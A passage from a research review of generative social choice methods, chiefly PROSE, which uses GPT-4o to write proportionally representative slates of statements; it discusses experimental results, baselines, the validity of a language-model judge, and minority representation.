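In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Jay Chooi and colleagues use a much easier generative query, which only draws a random statement from a fixed distribution, such as a language model's responses to one prompt. Their algorithm draws a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite, until one statement is left.

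With high probability, no group has a proportionate claim to veto the result. A group of 30% has such a claim if all its members prefer the same 70% of the distribution, plus a small tolerance, to the chosen statement. The proof does not depend on how well a model optimizes anything, so it has no counterpart to the unknown γ, δ and μ. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 required statements, regardless of the population's size. In simulations, a related veto rule did very well with only 20 statements and 20 voters.

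The choice of distribution determines how much each group can veto. If a model rarely writes anything that a minority likes, the minority will struggle to find enough preferred statements to block a bad one. Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing a random voter and having the model write from that person's point of view.

Their simulations also give some evidence of the bias that worries Boehmer and colleagues. A GPT model wrote consensus statements on abortion from descriptions of 20 simulated voters. The average tolerance needed to protect the model's statement from a veto was 0.003 for a mixed population and 0.107 for an all-conservative one, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule in the all-conservative case. Sampling avoids much of this problem, but it produces only one statement. A minority can block what it most dislikes, but a PROSE slate can include a statement of the minority's own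 view.

### Choosing people instead of statements

Kraiczy and colleagues want a chatbot to consult simulated people before it answers a contentious question, an approach called simulation-augmented generation. To avoid the many model calls that generative social choice needs, their method selects people before it generates any text. A small model predicts an embedding of each simulated person's answer. A clustering algorithm chooses k people, and only those k write answers. The algorithm gives everyone an equal budget and expands a circle around each person's predicted answer. When the people inside a circle have n/k of the budget left between them, the algorithm selects the person at the centre and deducts that amount from the group's budgets. A large group with similar views therefore gets several representatives.

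The guarantee weakens as the gap between the simulations and the real people (α) and the error in the predicted embeddings (η) grow. If a group's members all lie within an angle β of some answer, the method guarantees representatives within β + 2α + 4η of at least one member. Kraiczy and colleagues can measure η by running every simulation, but they had no data for measuring α. In tests on political questions and personal advice, their method represented the simulated people proportionally more often than standard clustering or random choice did, though less reliably as k grew.

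The saving also narrows the set of candidates. Each answer comes from one simulated person, so the method cannot write a compromise that nobody would have proposed.

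## What the experiments measured and found

Boehmer and colleagues compared PROSE with four simpler ways of producing a slate, using four sets of opinions. They used a second GPT-4o prompt to rate the slates on behalf of the people who held the opinions, who took no part in the evaluation. In the earlier pilot by Fish and colleagues, human participants rated the slate.

### The four sets of opinions

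Three of the sets come from a public collection of patients' drug reviews, each with a rating from 1 to 10. Two cover the same contraceptive pill, and the third covers Contrave, a weight-loss drug. Each set has 80 reviews and a budget of 160 words, or two words per reviewer. PROSE received the text of the reviews but not the ratings.

The researchers used the ratings to choose the reviews. More than 70% of the original Contrave reviewers gave a 9 or 10, so one kind of favourable statement would have suited most of them. For Contrave and the "balanced" contraceptive set, the researchers drew eight reviews at each rating. The "imbalanced" contraceptive set has 20 reviews each at ratings 1, 5 and 10, and 10 each at ratings 2 and 9. Selecting reviews this way makes the task harder on average, but it also removes the case that most worries critics of simple vote counts, a small minority alongside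 a large majority.

The fourth set comes from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Boehmer and colleagues picked 41 of its 2,031 users by hand so that their suggestions would overlap. The budget was 164 words, or four per person. A real consultation might have much less overlap, and PROSE's results on this set don't show how well it would perform then.

### The baselines

- Contextless zero-shot is a single GPT-4o prompt that gives the topic and the word limit. It requests a proportional slate of the general population's opinions, which the model has to guess.
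- Zero-shot adds the participants' texts to that prompt.
- Clustering groups the participants by text embeddings, using an algorithm that chooses the number of groups. GPT-4o then writes one statement per group, within the group's share of the words.
- PROSE-UnitCost runs PROSE's algorithm with five statements of any length instead of a word budget. Its slates were two to three times as long as the budget for the other methods.

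PROSE-UnitCost stands in for the 2023 method, which needs survey answers that these datasets lack. The zero-shot prompt did not reliably keep to its word limit. With a limit of 160 words, it produced about 105 for the balanced contraceptive set and about 280 for the imbalanced one.

### The scores

Each cell below gives the mean utility on a scale from 1 to 6, the lower quartile (a quarter of participants score at or below it), and the share of sampled statements that violate cBJR.

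| Method | Contraceptive, balanced | Contraceptive, imbalanced | Contrave | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 / 3.00 / 19% | 3.87 / 3.12 / 14% | 3.39 / 3.00 / 10% | 3.54 / 3.00 / 5% |
| PROSE-UnitCost | 3.05 / 2.06 / 31% | 3.11 / 2.17 / 34% | 3.20 / 2.00 / 20% | 2.76 / 2.02 / 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14 / 2.30 / 30% | 3.28 / 2.80 / 23% | 3.02 / 2.00 / 17% | 2.79 / 2.00 / 37% |
| Zero-shot | 2.76 / 2.00 / 65% | 3.10 / 2.09 / 36% | 2.75 / 2.00 / 39% | 3.06 / 2.00 / 13% |
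| Contextless zero-shot | 2.58 / 2.00 / 68% | 2.77 / 2.01 / 41% | 3.15 / 2.73 / 19% | 2.54 / 2.00 / 32% |

PROSE does best on all three measures in every set. Its lead in the mean ranges from 6% to 40%. The two smallest leads, over PROSE-UnitCost and the contextless prompt on the Contrave reviews, are not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.224 and 0.053). The other 14 leads are significant, and ten would remain so after a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 16 comparisons. These tests account only for variation between participants. Each method produced one slate per set, and PROSE chooses many of its groups at random, so a second run could score somewhat differently.

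A score of 3 means that the statement captures a majority of the details of someone's opinion, with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 means that it captures about two thirds. PROSE's averages therefore indicate partial representation, though Boehmer and colleagues consider them quite high for two or four words per person. PROSE differs most clearly from the baselines in the lower quartile, which is never below 3 for PROSE but is below 2.2 in 13 of the 16 baseline results. At a score of 2, a participant "would at best slightly agree" with the statement.

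On the Contrave dataset, GPT-4o surprisingly did better with the contextless prompt, which included none of the 80 reviews, than with a prompt containing all of them. It also did better than clustering. GPT-4o can evidently predict the usual opinions about a well-known drug, so this dataset is a weak test of whether a method uses what participants wrote.

PROSE-UnitCost scored lower than PROSE despite its much longer slates. Boehmer and colleagues explain that some participants had very low utility for their matched statement, so five statements were too few to cover the range of opinion. The slates support this explanation, because for all three drug sets the last two of the five statements call the drug a "mixed bag", which one would expect GPT-4o to write for leftover participants with little in common.

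However, PROSE's slates contain 12 to 19 statements, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of flexible lengths from the benefit of having more statements. A version of PROSE-UnitCost with about 14 short statements would have been a better test.

### How the violations were counted

For each set, Boehmer and colleagues sampled 100 of the statements PROSE had generated during its run and counted how many gave some group a valid complaint against each slate. Every slate had at least one such statement, so none of the 20 slates satisfies exact cBJR according to the evaluation scores, including PROSE's. The percentages measure how common the objections are but not how serious they are.

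The choice of test statements favours PROSE, which had already considered them when building its slate, while the baselines had not. It also leaves the slates untested against kinds of statement that PROSE did not generate. Fish and colleagues ran a more neutral check in their own study, testing each slate against the statements on the rival slate.

### A language model as the judge

The evaluation rated statements with a different and more expensive prompt than the one PROSE used to choose them, because reusing the same ratings would have given PROSE an unfair advantage. In the evaluation prompt, GPT-4o summarizes the participant's opinion, then lists what the statement leaves out and what it contradicts, before choosing a score.

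The evaluation matched participants to statements in a way that puts PROSE at a disadvantage against the two zero-shot baselines. For those baselines, Boehmer and colleagues chose the balanced matching with the highest total evaluation score, but PROSE kept the matching from its own ratings. Rematching PROSE's slates in the same way would typically raise its mean score by around 15%, for example from 3.42 to about 3.9. Clustering and PROSE-UnitCost also kept their own matchings, so PROSE does not have this disadvantage against them.

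The researchers then checked both rating prompts against real votes. In the full Bowling Green data, 51 users had upvoted at least five comments by other people and downvoted at least five. For each user, they drew five upvoted and five downvoted comments and had both prompts predict the user's approval of them from that user's own comments. Each prompt gave the upvoted comments a higher average score than the downvoted ones for 84% of users (confidence interval 72.5% to 92.1%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

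This is good evidence that GPT-4o can infer something about people's other opinions from a few comments. But the check is much easier than the task GPT-4o has in PROSE, where it must predict whether a particular person approves a particular statement at, say, level 4.5. The check only compares averages over five comments the person liked and five they disliked. There was no equivalent check for the drug reviews.

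The two prompts' outputs also had a correlation of only 0.13, measured on the gap between each user's average scores for upvoted and downvoted comments. Boehmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is independent of PROSE, but it is also a reason to doubt both prompts. If they were equally good measures of how strongly people feel and their errors were unrelated, each would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with the true strength of feeling. The errors don't look entirely unrelated, however, because each prompt was wrong about eight users and four of those users were the same, when chance would produce about one.

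Zhu, Yang and colleagues compared model judges with human ones on a larger scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). They recruited 4,500 people in the US, each of whom wrote an opinion on one of ten public questions and rated a summary that a language model had written from other people's opinions. Off-the-shelf models then rated the same summaries from the point of view of the same people. None of these models' ratings correlated with the human ratings above 0.4. A small model that the researchers trained on human ratings averaged a correlation of about 0.48.

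These judges rated whole summaries, while PROSE's judge rates single statements, so the figures don't apply exactly to PROSE. Averages over 80 people are also more reliable than individual scores, as long as the judge's errors don't favour one method. GPT-4o wrote the statements for all five methods, so a general bias toward its own writing would not help PROSE in particular, but a bias toward short, emphatic statements might.

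### Can a model predict what people think?

Both PROSE and its evaluation depend on GPT-4o's ability to predict opinions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that this ability looks weak, especially on contested topics, and mentions generative social choice as one of the methods affected. The evidence comes from surveys designed for citizens' assemblies, in which people rate arguments and rank policies. An index measures how consistently the group's views on the arguments line up with its policy preferences. In one comparison the paper cites, 54 models averaged 0.18 on this index and 526 people averaged 0.34. Groups of five model agents also started with about a third of the diversity of opinion in human groups.

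This is only indirect evidence about PROSE, because most of these models answered without information about a particular person, while PROSE supplies the person's own words. A small pilot was closer to PROSE's setup, since Flechtner gave each agent a written profile based on a cluster of real participants. The agents' diversity then rose to 27.7, above the human figure of 18.8. The profiles themselves exaggerated somewhat, because they described each cluster's most distinctive views. But if GPT-4o also exaggerates when it reads a short comment, PROSE will underestimate how many people would accept a compromise.

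*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, provides more encouraging evidence. Its first chapter uses data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, fine-tuned on some of these choices, predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their own side. The models were older and mostly much smaller than GPT-4o, so model quality is probably not the only limit on prediction. The information a model has about each person also matters, and these models were trained on actual choices between policies.

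Blair and Larson similarly found that predictions in their abortion data improved as the model saw more of each person's written opinion. PROSE is easy to use because it can work from a single review or a few comments, but having so little text probably makes its predictions worse.

### What the slates look like

The slate for the balanced contraceptive set has 14 statements. Two of them are "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "This pill works well after initial side effects subside". Another says the pill "wreaks havoc on your body and emotions", and the next says it "wreaks havoc on emotions, skin, and weight". In the Bowling Green slate, six of the 19 statements are about traffic and three are about internet access.

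Boehmer and colleagues attribute these near-duplicates to how the algorithm lowers the approval level. Suppose a detailed 40-word statement needs 20 supporters, and 24 of 80 reviewers would approve it at level 4 but only 18 at level 4.5. The algorithm rejects it at 4.5. A 12-word version needs only six supporters. If six of the 24 approve it at 4.5, the algorithm adds it to the slate and removes those six from the pool. When the level drops to 4, the detailed statement has only 18 supporters left and fails again. The remaining 18 then get short statements with much the same content.

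This doesn't necessarily violate cBJR, and each reviewer may even be well matched, because many reviews make only one or two points. But the reader gets several versions of one opinion and loses the detail that the longer statement would have contained. For Bowling Green, the clustering slate calls for a traffic circle at Kereiakes Park, which a council could act on, while the PROSE slate has the vaguer statement "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions."

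*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for choosing from opinions that participants had written themselves, using discussions about protest on Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. On the more divisive questions, choosing the opinions with the most approvals left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Rules based on justified representation did much better for very short slates, but a rule that simply sought diverse opinions could do better than them on longer ones.

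Hafid and colleagues also designed DiverseBJR, a variant of BJR that skips an opinion if its votes are too close to those of one already chosen, but only when a check finds that balanced representation is still achievable. With two or three opinions, it usually left the fewest people unrepresented and had little redundancy. However, its definition of "close" was very loose in the main experiments, since two opinions could count as close even if 80% of participants voted differently on them. PROSE would need a stricter test and something useful to replace the duplicates, since cBJR would still entitle a large group to its share of the words.

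The drug reviewers' ratings, which PROSE never saw, also allow a check on proportionality that doesn't rely on a language model's scores. In the imbalanced contraceptive set, 30 of the 80 reviewers gave a 9 or 10, which entitles them to 60 of the 160 words. PROSE's slate has five clearly favourable statements totalling about 55 words, along with about 80 words of clearly hostile statements and 20 of mixed ones. The 30 reviewers who gave a 1 or 2 are also entitled to only 60 words, so the slate leans negative unless many of those who gave a 5 were mainly complaining. Clustering produces about 57 words of favourable statements, about 100 of hostile ones and no mixed statements.

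### Minority views

Ordinary summaries by language models tend to represent minority views less well. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. They then had 18 models summarize the opinions and scored the results with their trained judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, representation scores for people who thought they were in the minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

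The researchers also identified minorities by looking for opinions whose text was unusual. This method picked out mostly different people, but the models represented them less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the participants at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

These results strengthen the case for a method that reserves space for small groups. PROSE was not one of the systems tested, and its own experiments didn't score minorities separately. PROSE's lower quartile was higher, which shows that fewer people were badly represented, but not whether those people held unusual views.

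*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) describes a finer kind of audit that could help to answer that. Every selected candidate has a price of 1, and voters pay only for candidates they approve. The supporters of an unselected candidate together may have at most 1 left over. The budget each voter needs for these conditions to hold measures that voter's influence.

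In the earlier example with three agents and the slate {α, β, β′}, agents 1 and 2 share the price of α, and agent 3 pays for both β and β′. Agents 1 and 2 have at most 1 left over between them, because otherwise they could afford α′. Their budgets therefore add up to at most 2, while agent 3 alone needs at least 2. Unlike a count of violations, these budgets show who has too much influence and by how much.

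The method can audit a slate regardless of how it was chosen, but it requires data on which statements each person approves. For PROSE's slates, those approvals would again be estimates from GPT-4o unless participants rated the statements themselves. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such ratings or a rerun of PROSE with a newer model.
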